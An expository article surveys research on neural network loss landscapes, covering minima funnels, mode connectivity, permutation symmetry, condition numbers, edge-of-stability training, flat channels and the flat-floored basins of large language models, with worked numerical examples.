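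Verpoort and colleagues found two types of landscape. When the network was shallow or there was plenty of data, the landscape was a funnel. When the network was deep and there was little data, there were many more minima, but they had similar losses and the barriers between them were low, so it hardly mattered which one training reached. Verpoort and colleagues contrast this second type with the landscapes of materials that form glass, where minima lie in groups within groups and a cooling material gets trapped.

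The number of minima can grow quickly when a network gains a layer or has less training data. One example comes from networks with about 70 weights, trained to predict which of four shapes three atoms will settle into. With 1,000 training examples, a search found 3,630 minima for a network with two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) and 13,298 for one with three. With 100 examples, it found 65,591 and 193,036, and these lists were far from complete.

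On the same task, networks with one hidden layer kept a single-funnel landscape even when every training label was wrong, although they did worse than guessing on new data. A single funnel is therefore evidence that a network can be trained, but not that it will generalise.

In a summary for general readers, *Why is the training of artificial neural networks so effective?*, the same researchers use their results to explain why it is surprisingly easy to find a step size and a batch size that train a deep network well. They attribute this to the simple geometry of the landscape.

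The main limitation is that cataloguing minima and transition states is practical only for small networks. *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks* (2018) studied networks for one of the simplest tasks in the field, deciding whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The number of minima grew with the number of hidden units, and a stronger penalty on large weights made the landscape closer to a single bowl. This penalty adds a quadratic bowl to the loss, so it may create part of the funnel that researchers find.

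*Physics-Inspired Interpretability Of Machine Learning Models* (2023) continues this line of work and proposes a different use for the graphs. In both molecules and networks, minima that lie close together and are separated from the rest by high barriers tend to have features in common. Barrier heights are harder to interpret in networks. For a molecule, a barrier's height determines how often one shape changes into another at a given temperature. Training has no exact equivalent of temperature, although the step size and the random choice of examples play a similar role.

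### Low-loss paths between trained networks

Researchers cannot list the minima of a large network, so they train it several times from different random starting weights and look for paths between the trained networks. In 2018, two groups independently reported paths along which the loss stays low, a phenomenon called mode connectivity.

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, kept the two trained networks fixed and joined them by two straight segments that meet at a third set of weights, the bend, which starts halfway between them. At each step, the method picks a random point on the path, computes the loss there, and moves the bend to reduce it. They also used a smooth curve, (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the trained networks, θ is the set of weights the method adjusts, and t runs from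 0 to 1.

The training loss and test error were almost constant along these paths for a 164-layer image classifier trained on photographs in 100 classes. Test error was much higher along straight lines between trained networks. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, it reached 90% in the middle of the line for one classifier, the same as guessing, and 80% and 66% for two others.

Garipov and colleagues also checked that the paths did not just connect equivalent versions of the same network. Averaging the predictions of two networks usually reduces the error if the networks differ, but changes nothing if they are equivalent. When they averaged the predictions of one endpoint with those of a network at least 40% of the way along the path, the pair did as well as the two endpoints combined.

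*Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (Draxler et al., 2018) adapts AutoNEB, a method from molecular physics. The method places a chain of networks between two trained networks and moves each one downhill, but only at right angles to the chain, so that they do not slide back into the minima at either end. Where the loss between two neighbours is higher than expected, it inserts more networks. The whole process takes about as much computation as training the network once.

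Draxler and colleagues trained ten networks for each architecture, which makes 45 pairs. Nine paths connecting all ten networks were enough to give an upper limit on the barrier for every pair, because joining a path from A to B with one from B to C gives a path from A to C whose highest point is the higher of the two. They then tried to replace the worst path. The best paths were essentially flat in both training and test loss, although the test error rose slightly. They concluded that the minima are better described as points in one connected region of low loss than as the bottoms of separate valleys.

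They also describe two earlier studies, by Ballard and colleagues, of networks with one hidden layer. In the first, high barriers separated the minima when the layer had three units but disappeared when it had more. The second, *Energy landscapes for machine learning* (Ballard, Das and colleagues, 2017), found no significant barriers for a network that classifies handwritten digits. However, that network got 14.8% of the digits wrong, whereas even a linear classifier gets only 12% wrong.

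### How an extra unit removes a barrier

The two-weight network shows why width helps. Its minima (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are separated by a barrier of 0.5. Adding a second hidden unit gives the network four weights and changes its output from ab to a₁b₁ + a₂b₂. The old minima become a = b = (1, 0) and a = b = (−1, 0). The straight line between them still passes through the point where all the weights are zero and the loss is 0.5. But if a and b move together around a circle, as (cos t, sin t), the output stays at cos²t + sin²t = 1 and the loss stays at zero.

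A path with one bend does almost as well. With the bend at a = b = (0, 1.19), the loss peaks at 0.086 instead of 0.5.

In larger networks, an upper limit on a barrier is reliable only if the loss is checked closely enough along the path. *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (2026) tests a path-finding method on a surface with two minima. When the penalty on the path's length was too weak, most of the path's points lay in the low ground around the minima, and the path crossed the barrier in large steps. To guard against such gaps, Draxler and colleagues also measured the loss at nine points between each pair of neighbours.

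### Swapping hidden units

Some of the barrier on a straight line between two minima comes from the arbitrary order of the hidden units. In the network with four weights, the settings a = b = (1, 0) and a = b = (0, 1) are the same network with its two hidden units swapped. Halfway between them, the output is 0.5 and the loss is 0.125, so the line crosses a barrier even though both ends are the same network. Reordering the units in one copy to match the other removes this barrier. A layer with ten units has about 3.6 million possible orders, and each order gives another copy of every minimum.

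Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that this explains most of the barriers between trained networks. If so, a straight line between two solutions should have low loss after a suitable reordering of the units. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) presents three algorithms that find such an order. They joined wide ResNets by a straight line with no barrier but failed for narrow ones. According to *BUMP* (2026), these successes were limited to networks with one kind of normalisation and 16 to 32 times the usual width. Jordan and colleagues later extended them to other kinds of normalisation. In 2025, Theus and colleagues found the first straight low-loss paths between transformers, the architecture behind language models, by allowing a wider set of transformations than reordering.

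There is more direct evidence that the symmetry causes the barrier. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) reviews networks in which researchers fix some of each unit's weights so that two units can no longer swap places. Separately trained copies of these networks have low loss on the straight line between them, even when their units are not reordered. But width alone can have the same effect. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025), averaging the weights of separately trained networks gave a network with about the same test accuracy as the originals when the networks were wide enough.

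In linear networks, each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that, for a family of these networks with at least two hidden units per layer, a path of minima connects any two global minima once the units are suitably reordered.

*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes a weak version of the conjecture from a strong one. In the weak version, the units of any two networks can be ordered to remove the barrier between them, but the order that works for networks A and B may not work for A and C. In the strong version, a single order for each network removes the barriers between all pairs. Only the strong version fits the picture of one basin that contains all the solutions.

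### From connected minima to a single funnel

If training always ends in the same connected region of low loss, it never gets trapped in a second deep funnel, as the 38-atom cluster does. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard apply this reasoning to networks trained to satisfy a differential equation. They found a high barrier on the straight line between two solutions and a curved path around it along which the loss stays flat, and concluded that different starting weights lead to the same basin.

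*Loss Patterns of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a theorem by Nguyen that, under mild assumptions, the set of all weights with loss at or below any given level is connected, so the loss surface has no isolated funnels at any height. The theorem applies to networks with many more weights than they need to fit the data, so it does not cover the two-weight network with its two basins.

The evidence for funnels from trained networks is weaker than it looks, because it comes only from solutions that training reached. A low-loss path between two of these solutions shows that the floor of the landscape is connected, but a funnel also needs higher minima that descend in steps towards the floor. Verpoort and colleagues sampled such minima and Draxler and colleagues did not, so Verpoort's evidence for funnels is stronger, though only for small networks.

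The path-finding methods also have an advantage over training, because they are given both ends of the path. *The energy landscape of a simple neural network* (2017) gives an example in which this matters. In a network with 136 weights, AutoNEB's predecessor found low paths from poor minima to the best one. The surface along these paths is flat and slightly bumpy until it drops suddenly near the best minimum, so gradient descent has little slope to follow towards it.

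Even along a flat path, training may drift in only one direction. Suppose the two-weight network is on its curve of minima, ab = 1, and the training answers are noisy, so the mismatch r between output and answer is rarely exactly zero. A step of gradient descent with step size η changes a to a − ηrb and b to b − ηra, which multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²r². Each step therefore moves the weights towards a = b, whatever the sign of r. With a step size of 0.1 and a mismatch of 0.5, a² − b² halves in about 280 steps. Noisy training thus drifts from (4, 0.25) towards (1, 1), where the curvature is lowest.

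*Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* reports a related effect in large networks. Curvature rises along low-loss paths as they leave each minimum, so noise pushes the weights back towards the minimum they came from. Training stays near one solution even though a path of nearly constant loss leads to another. The effective barriers created by this rise in curvature last longer into training than the barriers in the loss itself.

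The loss can also rise steeply beside a low-loss path. Calatrava, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *SAM-on-the-Curve*, note that the usual method controls the loss only on the path, so they searched for paths whose surroundings also have low loss. In one image classifier, this reduced the variance of the loss along the path from 0.056 to 0.0021. *Sampling the space of solutions of an artificial neural network* (2025) describes the whole low-loss region of its network as spiky. The solutions that gradient descent finds lie on the spikes, and the winding paths between them run through a denser region in the middle.

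Mode connectivity is therefore good evidence that large networks have no deep, isolated traps among the solutions that training normally reaches. It does not show whether the rest of the landscape slopes towards those solutions. That question has become more pressing as researchers find mode connectivity in other kinds of network, such as the generative and contrastive models in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026).

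### A funnel without a funnel-like profile

A landscape can have a funnel of minima without a funnel-like profile, and vice versa. Between −30 and 30, the one-dimensional Rastrigin function has a funnel of 61 minima that step down to the lowest one. In a fine sample of that interval, about 30% of the points have values in the lowest tenth of the function's range, compared with 32% for a smooth parabola. Its profile is therefore bowl-like, with a wide bottom and many small spurs.

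By contrast, the smooth bowl that curves equally in three directions has a funnel-like profile but only one minimum, so it has no arrangement of minima.

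## Bowls, valleys and flat floors: the shape around one solution

A smooth bowl has one minimum and no barriers, but gradient descent can take tens of thousands of steps to get near the bottom. The number of steps depends on how much the curvature differs between directions.

### How fast gradient descent moves down a bowl

A quadratic bowl is a surface that rises with the square of the distance from a single minimum. It can rise faster in some directions than in others. Along its principal directions, the loss is

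½(λ₁x₁² + λ₂x₂² + …)

where x₁ is the distance from the minimum in the first direction, λ₁ is the curvature in that direction, and so on. As near any minimum, a step of size η multiplies each distance by 1 − ηλ. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, give the example of a bowl with curvatures of 20 and 1. The step size must stay below 2/20, or 0.1. With a step size of 0.09, training converges in both directions. With 0.11, it converges in the gentle direction but overshoots further and further in the steep one.

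The steepest direction therefore limits the step size for every direction. A common choice is 1/λmax, where λmax is the largest curvature. One step then reaches the bottom in the steepest direction, but in the gentlest direction it multiplies the distance to the bottom by 1 − λmin/λmax, where λmin is the smallest non-zero curvature. This factor equals 1 − 1/κ, where κ = λmax/λmin is the condition number.

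| Condition number κ | Distance left after one step | Steps to cut the distance tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 22 |
| 100 | 99% | 229 |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | about 23,000 |

Suppose the curvatures are 10,000 and 1, and training starts at a distance of 1 from the minimum in both directions. The loss falls from about 5,000 to 0.5 in one step, then takes about 23,000 more steps to reach 0.005. The surface is smooth, even though a plot of the loss over time looks as if training has hit an obstacle. The landscape profile would be bowl-like, as it was for the unevenly curved bowl described earlier. Researchers blame this kind of poor conditioning for some of the difficulty of training physics-informed networks.

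Momentum, which adds part of the previous step to each new one, cuts the 23,000 steps to roughly 115 with the best settings, because the number of steps then grows with √κ instead of κ. Using a different step size in each direction also helps. With step sizes of 1/10,000 in the steep direction and 1 in the gentle one, training reaches the minimum of this bowl in one step. The optimiser Adam does something similar by rescaling the step for each weight, but this helps only if the principal directions line up with individual weights. If the steep direction changes two weights by equal amounts and the gentle one changes them by opposite amounts, both weights have the same curvature, and rescaling them separately does not help.

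### Why large networks rarely sit in bowls

A bowl curves upwards in every direction, but the loss around a large trained network is nearly flat in many directions. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, report that the Hessians of trained networks consistently have a few large eigenvalues and many near zero.

Much of this follows from counting equations and unknowns. *Theory of Deep Learning II* (Liao and Poggio, 2017) treats a perfect fit as a system of equations, with one equation for each training example and one unknown for each weight. If N equations in K weights have a solution, the solutions form a set with at least K − N dimensions. The two-weight network has one equation, so its solutions form a curve. The argument is rigorous for networks whose units compute polynomials, but only a guide for others.

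The same count applies to the Inception classifier that memorised random labels, which has about 1.65 million weights. Fitting ten outputs for each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images takes 500,000 equations, so its perfect fits would form a set with at least 1.15 million dimensions. With a squared-error loss, each equation adds curvature in only one direction at a perfect fit, so at least 1.15 million of the 1.65 million Hessian eigenvalues would be exactly zero.

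Liao and Poggio also tested the idea on an image classifier with 188,810 weights. They trained it until it was close to a global minimum, then added random noise to each layer's weights, with a tenth of the spread of those weights, and resumed training. They did this four times and reached four different solutions. In a true bowl, all four runs would have returned to the same point. Liao and Poggio pictured the landscape as separate basins with flat floors, although later work on mode connectivity found low-loss paths between solutions that look separate.

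The condition number κ is hard to pin down because so many eigenvalues are small. It depends on the smallest non-zero curvature, and deciding whether a computed value of 10⁻⁸ counts as zero can change κ by several orders of magnitude. The smallest curvatures may also matter little for training. At a distance of 1 from the minimum, a direction with a curvature of 10⁻⁶ adds only 0.0000005 to the loss, so slow progress along it does little harm.

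When a few eigenvalues are large and the rest are small, the loss can also be flat in nearly every direction and very steep in a few. Suppose a network has a million weights, with 100 curvatures of 10 and all the others zero, so the average curvature is 0.001. If the surface is quadratic, moving a distance of 10 in a random direction raises the loss by about 0.05. Moving the same distance in one of the steep directions raises it by 500.

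### Fast progress without a bowl

The rate of 1 − 1/κ comes from a surface that curves upwards everywhere. In 1963, Polyak and Łojasiewicz separately described a weaker condition that guarantees a similar rate. If L is the loss, L* its lowest value and ‖∇L‖ the length of the gradient, the condition is

½‖∇L‖² ≥ μ(L − L*)

for some constant μ above zero. The squared gradient is at least a constant times the excess loss, so the ground has to be steep wherever the loss is high.

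Suppose no curvature exceeds β and the step size is 1/β. Each step then lowers the loss by at least ‖∇L‖²/(2β). By the condition, this is at least (μ/β)(L − L*), so every step removes at least a fraction μ/β of the excess loss. On a quadratic bowl, μ is the smallest curvature and β is the largest, so the fraction is 1/κ.

The condition does not require the surface to be convex. On a convex surface, the loss between two points never rises above the straight line joining their heights. The two-weight surface ½(ab − 1)² is not convex, because the loss is zero at the minima (4, 0.25) and (0.25, 4) but 6.2 halfway between them. On this surface ½‖∇L‖² equals (a² + b²) × L, so the condition holds with μ = 1 wherever a² + b² is at least 1, a region that contains whole curves of minima.

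The condition also means that the path straight downhill from a point with excess loss L − L* is at most √(2(L − L*)/μ) long. Along the path from (2, 1), where the loss is 0.5, a² + b² never falls below 3.6, so the path is at most 0.53 long. The minimum that training reaches is about 0.49 from the starting point.

Any point with zero gradient and excess loss breaks the condition, so a region where it holds cannot contain a saddle above the lowest loss or a poor local minimum. On the two-weight surface, the condition fails at the origin, which is a saddle. The downhill path from (1, −1) leads straight to it and stops. The condition is therefore more useful for the region around a network's starting weights than for a whole landscape. Sun and colleagues mention proofs that gradient descent on extremely wide networks reaches a global minimum without entering the areas that contain poor local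 minima. Many such proofs rely on showing that a version of the condition holds near the starting weights.

A surface can also break the condition without having any barriers. Sun and colleagues give an example with two weights, v and w, in which the network's output is −v(w − 1)²/8 and the loss is (1 − output)². Along the whole line w = 1, the output is zero, the loss is 1 and the gradient is zero. At (v, w) = (1, 1), every small move leaves the loss the same or raises it, so gradient descent stays there. But the loss can reach zero without ever rising if v first moves along the line to −8 and w then moves from 1 to 2.

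### The stability limit

Because the step size must stay below 2 divided by the sharpness, training with a fixed step size η can settle only at a minimum whose sharpness is below 2/η, the stability limit.

Cohen and colleagues trained networks on the whole training set at every step and measured the sharpness. While the sharpness was below 2/η, it tended to rise, which they call progressive sharpening. On a quadratic bowl, the weights would diverge once the sharpness crossed this limit. In one run, a network with two hidden layers and a step size of 0.01 reached the limit of 200, its weights began to oscillate in the sharpest direction, and the loss spiked about 215 steps later. The loss then resumed falling, with many short rises, while the sharpness stayed at or just above the limit. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability.

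They found the same behaviour in image classifiers with several architectures and in a small transformer. To show that the step size was limiting the sharpness, they cut it from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run. The sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped near the new limit.

In an image classifier called VGG, sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 during training with a method that follows the downhill path almost exactly. To stay stable along that whole path, gradient descent would need a step size below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, it finished in 329 steps, and the stability limit on sharpness was 12.5. The same network trained on the same data can therefore have a sharpness of around 12 or over 2,000, depending on the step size. Comparing the sharpness of two networks means little unless their step sizes are the same or the comparison allows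 for the difference.

Progressive sharpening is weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the sharpness also tends to drop at the end of training, because the loss becomes less curved as the network's answers become more confident. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) adds that sharpening happens only if the level at which the sharpness would stabilise is above its starting level and the effective step size leaves room for it to rise.

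### Why training does not diverge at the limit

Damian and colleagues explained in 2023 why the weights do not diverge. A quadratic bowl has the same curvature everywhere, but the curvature of a network's loss changes from place to place. When the weights swing back and forth across a valley, the average slope along the valley differs from the slope at the bottom, and this difference pushes them towards places where the valley is wider. The swings shrink once the sharpness has fallen below the limit.

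The two-weight surface shows this. If training starts at (4, 0.26), close to the minimum at (4, 0.25), with a step size of 0.15, the sharpness is about 16, above the limit of 13.3. The swings grow, raising the loss from 0.0008 to about 2.5 after 13 steps. By then the swings have moved the weights along the valley, and the loss starts to fall. Training settles near (3.1, 0.32), where the sharpness is 9.7.

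In this example the sharpness ends well below the limit, but in the networks of Cohen and colleagues it hovers at the limit. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* that a wide gap is common in simple problems of this type. They constructed a different simple function on which gradient descent ends with the sharpness just below 2/η, as it does in large networks.

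Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, asks why training goes to the limit from any starting point. His argument adds up the change in loss over all steps. If d is the length of a step and r is a weighted average of the curvature along it, then

sum of d² × (2/η − r) = 2 × (starting loss − final loss)

The loss can fall only by a finite amount, so if the weights keep moving enough that the sum of d² grows without bound, the average of r must approach 2/η.

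The argument depends on the weights continuing to move. Consider the bowl ½x² with a step size of 0.1, starting at x = 1. The curvature is 1 everywhere, far below the limit of 2/η = 20. The steps shrink so quickly that the squares of their lengths add up to only 0.053. Multiplying this by 20 − 1 gives 1, which is twice the drop in loss, so the formula holds even though the curvature never moves towards 20. Litman's result thus explains why the curvature levels off at 2/η in a run that keeps moving, but not why a network's sharpness rises.

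### Small batches and language models

Most training uses a small random batch of examples at each step, a method called stochastic gradient descent. Sharpness then levels off below 2/η, and smaller batches lead to lower values. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, extend the explanation by Damian and colleagues to this case. They estimate the level as

2/η − ηβσ²/(4α)

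Here α is the rate at which training would raise the sharpness if nothing opposed the increase, β is how strongly swings across the valley lower the sharpness, and σ² is the variance of the gradient noise in the sharpest direction.

The formula comes from two balances. First, the sharpness stops changing when the swings are just large enough to cancel the sharpening, which fixes their average squared size at 2α/β. Second, random errors add η²σ² to that squared size at every step, so it stays constant only if it shrinks by the same amount between errors, which requires the sharpness to be below 2/η. The variance of the errors is roughly inversely proportional to the batch size, so halving the batch doubles the gap if α and β stay the same. With a step size of 0.01, where the limit is 200, a gap of 20 would become 40.

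Liao and colleagues report that the measured gaps agree with the formula for three types of network trained on CIFAR-10. But Cohen and colleagues warn that with small batches the sharpness does not always settle at a fixed value, and the formula applies only when it does.

*How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* tracks language models with 93 million and 170 million weights. Their sharpness is very low at the random starting weights, jumps after the first update and then falls steeply, the reverse of progressive sharpening. When the researchers raised the step size to its full value within just 16 steps, the loss spiked and then stalled, and larger step sizes gave higher spikes. Language model training usually starts with a warm-up, during which the step size grows gradually. One reason for this, according to these results, is that the step size has to stay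 small until the sharpness has fallen. Within a range, a larger final step size needed a proportionally longer warm-up.

Later in training, small batches widen the basin and large batches deepen it. The researchers therefore recommend starting with small batches and increasing the batch size late in training.

These models use a variant of Adam, and the study's theory shows that the stability limit of 2/η applies to the curvature after the optimiser has rescaled the directions. On the bowl with curvatures of 10,000 and 1, rescaling the steep direction by 1/10,000 makes both curvatures 1 and raises the largest stable step size from 0.0002 to 2. The ordinary sharpness of a model trained with Adam therefore can't be compared directly with 2/η.

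### Valleys with one steep side

The curvature given by the Hessian at a minimum is the same in a direction and its opposite, so it can't show whether one side of a valley is steeper than the other. He, Huang and Yuan showed in *Asymmetric Valleys* (2019) that in many directions around the solutions of trained networks, the loss rises abruptly on one side and slowly on the other. They found that batch normalisation was a major cause.

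Asymmetry matters because the loss surface for new data differs slightly from the one for the training data. Suppose the training loss along one direction has its minimum at 0 and rises by 10 per unit to the left and by 1 per unit to the right. Suppose the loss on new data has the same shape, but its minimum is equally likely to be at −0.1 or 0.1. Weights at 0 would then have a loss of 0.1 or 1 on new data, an average of 0.55. Weights at 0.1 would have a loss of 0.2 or 0, an average of 0.1, although their training loss is higher.

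He and colleagues proved a general version of this result, assuming that the two surfaces differ by a random shift. They also showed that averaging the weights from many points late in training tends to give a solution on the gentle side. A landscape profile would not show the asymmetry, because it leaves out where the points are.

### Channels that run to infinity

Some valleys have no lowest point. In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) found channels along which the loss keeps falling, but extremely slowly, while some weights grow without limit.

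A channel forms when two hidden units become nearly identical. Their input weights move closer together, while one output weight grows towards plus infinity and the other towards minus infinity. The two large contributions almost cancel, leaving the difference between two nearly equal functions multiplied by a large number. In the limit, the pair computes the derivative of the unit's function, which a single unit cannot do.

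Suppose the two units compute tanh, and the network should output the derivative of tanh at 0, which is 1. If the inputs to the units are 0.1 and −0.1 and the output weights are 5 and −5, the result is 0.9967. If the inputs are 0.01 and −0.01 and the output weights are 50 and −50, it is 0.99997. The output weights have to grow tenfold to remove nearly all of the 0.3% error, so the loss is almost flat along the channel.

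Martinelli and colleagues trained many small networks from ordinary random starting weights to reproduce given functions. On every task, a substantial share ended up in channels, and the share was larger for rougher functions. The channel solutions had about the same range of training losses as ordinary minima. A researcher who looked only at the loss curve would think that training had finished at a flat minimum. The team identified channels by their very large output weights, nearly identical input weights, and updates that mostly continued along the channel.

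Along their length, these channels are flatter than ordinary minima, with curvature close to zero. The largest curvature across them was higher than at ordinary minima and grew during training. A channel would therefore count as sharp by a score based only on the largest eigenvalue, but would look flat in a plot along its length. The condition number also keeps growing, since there is no final point at which to measure it.

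The experiments used small, fully connected networks and mostly followed the downhill path in very small steps. It is still unclear how often large models end up in such channels. Larger steps might keep training out of the sharpest parts, because the stability limit would apply there too.

### The flat floors of language models

The basins of large language models look even less like bowls. When Chen and colleagues shifted the weights at random, they found flat floors and steep walls. The floor was wider in larger models. Qwen2.5 with half a billion weights had no clear floor, the 7-billion version had one, and the 32-billion version had one nearly twice as wide.

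For the version with 7 billion weights, the paper reports scores for shifts of increasing size, measured as the typical change in each weight. The score on a mathematics test stayed at exactly 0.84 up to a shift of 0.0015. The score on a coding test fell gradually at first, from 0.88 with no shift to 0.80 at 0.003 and 0.74 at 0.004, then dropped to 0.45 at 0.005 and zero at 0.006. The floor is level for some abilities and slightly sloping for others. Its exact width is uncertain, because the paper gives a noise level of 0.003 in one place and 0.03 in another for what seems to be the same result.

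The floor appears with right-or-wrong marking but not with scores based on the model's probabilities. To see how the marking can create it, suppose a model chooses between two answers and gives the correct one a probability of 0.9. As noise lowers this to 0.8 and then 0.6, the cross-entropy loss rises from 0.11 to 0.22 and 0.51. The mark stays at 1 until the probability drops below 0.5, when it falls to 0, so the width of the floor reflects how far above 0.5 the probability started.

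Long answers can make the walls steeper. If a model has a 99.9% chance of avoiding a fatal mistake at each of 300 words, it completes the answer correctly 74% of the time. If the chance per word falls to 99%, it succeeds only 5% of the time. A small, smooth decline in quality per word can therefore look like a sudden collapse of the ability.

Chen and colleagues argue that the floor is more than an effect of the marking. They asked the 7-billion-weight model for a strategy to hack into a government database, then repeated the request with nine randomly shifted copies. They turned off random sampling, so any change in the answer came from the shift. The wording changed but every copy refused, so the floor is not simply a region where the model writes the same words. This was only one prompt, though, and the marking accepts many differently worded refusals, so it still gives a changing output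 a constant score.

Measurements of the loss itself are more informative. Chen and colleagues trained a small language model with 127 million weights and measured its cross-entropy loss after adding random noise to the weights. The quadratic bowl column in the table shows what the loss would be if the rise between no noise and a noise level of 0.01 continued quadratically. The last column is for a copy they trained with random noise in the weights at every step, to widen its basin.

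| Noise level | Loss, ordinary training | Loss if the basin were a quadratic bowl | Loss, training with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.05 | 3.05 | 3.11 |
| 0.01 | 3.13 | 3.13 | 3.13 |
| 0.02 | 3.68 | 3.37 | 3.19 |
| 0.03 | 6.08 | 3.77 | 3.36 |
| 0.035 | 7.41 | 4.03 | 3.52 |

The loss rises smoothly from the centre outwards, so this model has no truly flat floor. However, its walls are steeper than those of a quadratic bowl, and scoring answers as right or wrong does not cause that steepness. Training with noise made the basin much wider but slightly raised the loss at the centre. The model is tiny by current standards, and its basin may differ from those of larger models.

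Even the loss can be flat around very wide trained networks. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* shifted the weights of trained networks in a random direction, by the distance between two independently trained copies. As the networks got wider, the shift came to make almost no difference to test accuracy or test loss. Part of the reason may be that the distance did not grow much with width, so wider networks spread about the same total shift over more weights. If a few steep directions account for most of the curvature, a smaller share of a random shift lies along them as the number of weights grows.

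The same reasoning helps explain why Chen and colleagues saw scores collapse much sooner along the worst direction than along a random one. Directions in between can harm one ability but not others. The model's safety score collapsed quickly along the direction set by ten steps of training on harmful requests, while its scores for mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up.

There is also evidence that the floor is not perfectly even. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) reports that random shifts to a model's weights often produce versions that do better on a particular task. In one experiment, a small model learned to continue simple curves. When it had trained on many kinds of curve, random shifts gave a variety of plausible continuations, some better than the original model's. When it had trained only on the kind used in the test, it was already at the minimum and shifts did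 not improve it.

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeats the search on 18 models using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For each model, it tries 300 random shifts, keeps the 20 best-scoring ones and tests them on new problems. Some of the selected shifts still helped in 12 of the 18 models, and on average a fifth of them did. This is modest evidence, because a shift with no real effect would beat the original on new problems about half the time by luck. Unless the test required a clear margin, some of these improvements are probably chance.

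## Flat but rough regions, and why flatness alone is ambiguous

People who call a region of a loss landscape flat may mean that it has low curvature, low loss, or few bumps. A region can have any one of these properties without the others. A network on a high-loss plateau has learned almost nothing, although the curvature there may be as low as at an excellent solution.

### Three surfaces that look flat

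One weight, x, is enough to show the difference. In each row of the table, gradient descent starts at x = 4 with a step size of 0.01.

| Surface | Loss | Loss at x = 4 | Curvature | What gradient descent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low valley | 0.01x² | 0.16 | 0.02 everywhere | reaches x = 0.4, where the loss is 0.0016, in about 11,500 steps |
| High plateau | 1 − e^(−x²) | almost exactly 1 | −0.000007 at x = 4 | needs about 15 million steps to reach x = 1 |
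| Rippled slope | 0.01x² + 0.01(1 − cos 20πx) | 0.16 | 39.5 at the bottom of a dip, −39.5 on a crest | stops in the nearest dip, where the loss is 0.16 |

The curvature on the plateau is nearly 3,000 times smaller than in the valley, so a score based on the Hessian would rate the plateau as flatter. A plot of the loss over time would also look as if training had finished. Only the height of the loss distinguishes the plateau from a good solution. Some real networks, such as the language models described earlier, begin training in a similar place, with a high loss and very low sharpness at their random starting weights.

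The rippled slope is the low valley with ripples 0.02 high added to it. The two look the same from a distance, but the rippled one has 81 minima between −4 and 4. Its curvature depends on exactly where you measure it. It is 39.5 at the bottom of a dip, but 0.02 at a point 0.025 to the side, the same as in the smooth valley.

Low curvature at a minimum doesn't rule out ripples either. Stretching the rippled slope sideways by a factor of ten divides every curvature by 100, so the curvature at the dips falls to about 0.4. But the surface still has 81 dips, and the barriers are as high as before.

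### Measuring roughness

*Understanding Loss Landscapes of Neural Network Models in Solving Partial Differential Equations* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2021) measures the roughness of the loss along a line. It adds up the rises and falls in the loss to get the total variation, then divides that by the line's length and by the difference between the highest and lowest loss on the line. Between −4 and 4, this gives 0.25 for the low valley and about 2.3 for the rippled slope.

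Total variation is related to how hard it is to reach the bottom. On the rippled slope, the path from x = 4 to the lowest point climbs a total of about 0.72, although it starts only 0.16 above that point. The smooth valley has no climbs on the way down. Wu and colleagues note that gradient descent without noise fails on a rippled surface like this, and that training with random batches takes much longer on it than on a smooth one.

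Dividing by the range of the loss removes any information about height and steepness. The high plateau between x = 3 and x = 5 gets the same roughness value as a steep, steady slope of the same length, so roughness has to be read together with the loss.

Wu and colleagues repeat the calculation along random directions, scaled by filter normalisation. Their roughness index is the standard deviation of the results divided by their mean. The index is zero for any quadratic bowl, but it can also be zero for a very rough surface. If the ripples form perfect rings around the trained network, every direction gives the same value, so the standard deviation is zero. *Connecting the Hamiltonian structure to the QAOA energy and Fourier landscape structure* (2023), a study of a quantum algorithm, points out that the index measures how much the total variation differs between directions and seems unaffected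 by how large that variation is. The mean over the directions measures roughness more directly.

Wu and colleagues used their roughness index to compare two ways of training a network to solve the Poisson equation, which describes, for example, steady heat flow. The deep Galerkin method penalises the network's output for violating the equation. The deep Ritz method minimises an energy that is lowest for the correct solution. For a small residual network with 53 weights, the deep Ritz minimum looked flatter judging by the Hessian eigenvalues, but its roughness index was 0.44, against 0.06 for deep Galerkin.

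This is an example of a minimum that is flatter but rougher, though the evidence that roughness hurt accuracy is mixed. Deep Galerkin was far more accurate with wider networks, but deep Ritz had the lower error with the two narrowest, by factors of 32 and 19. At the width used for the roughness figures, the errors were almost equal. The difference in roughness nearly vanished in fully connected networks (0.23 against 0.22). In the residual networks, it shrank as the sampled region grew, from indices of 0.73 and 0.01 at a distance of 0.001 to 0.09 and 0.04 at 0.05.

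In the *Landscaper* study, Chen and colleagues found the opposite combination, sharp but apparently smooth, in the language model BERT. They examined copies of the model at several points in training. In one copy, between steps 20,000 and 40,000, the largest Hessian eigenvalue rose from 5.5 to 24.1 and the sum of the eigenvalues rose about tenfold. Over the same steps, their smoothness score, SMAD, fell from 0.107 to 0.065; lower values mean a smoother landscape. They conclude that the model settled into a steeper basin with a simpler shape.

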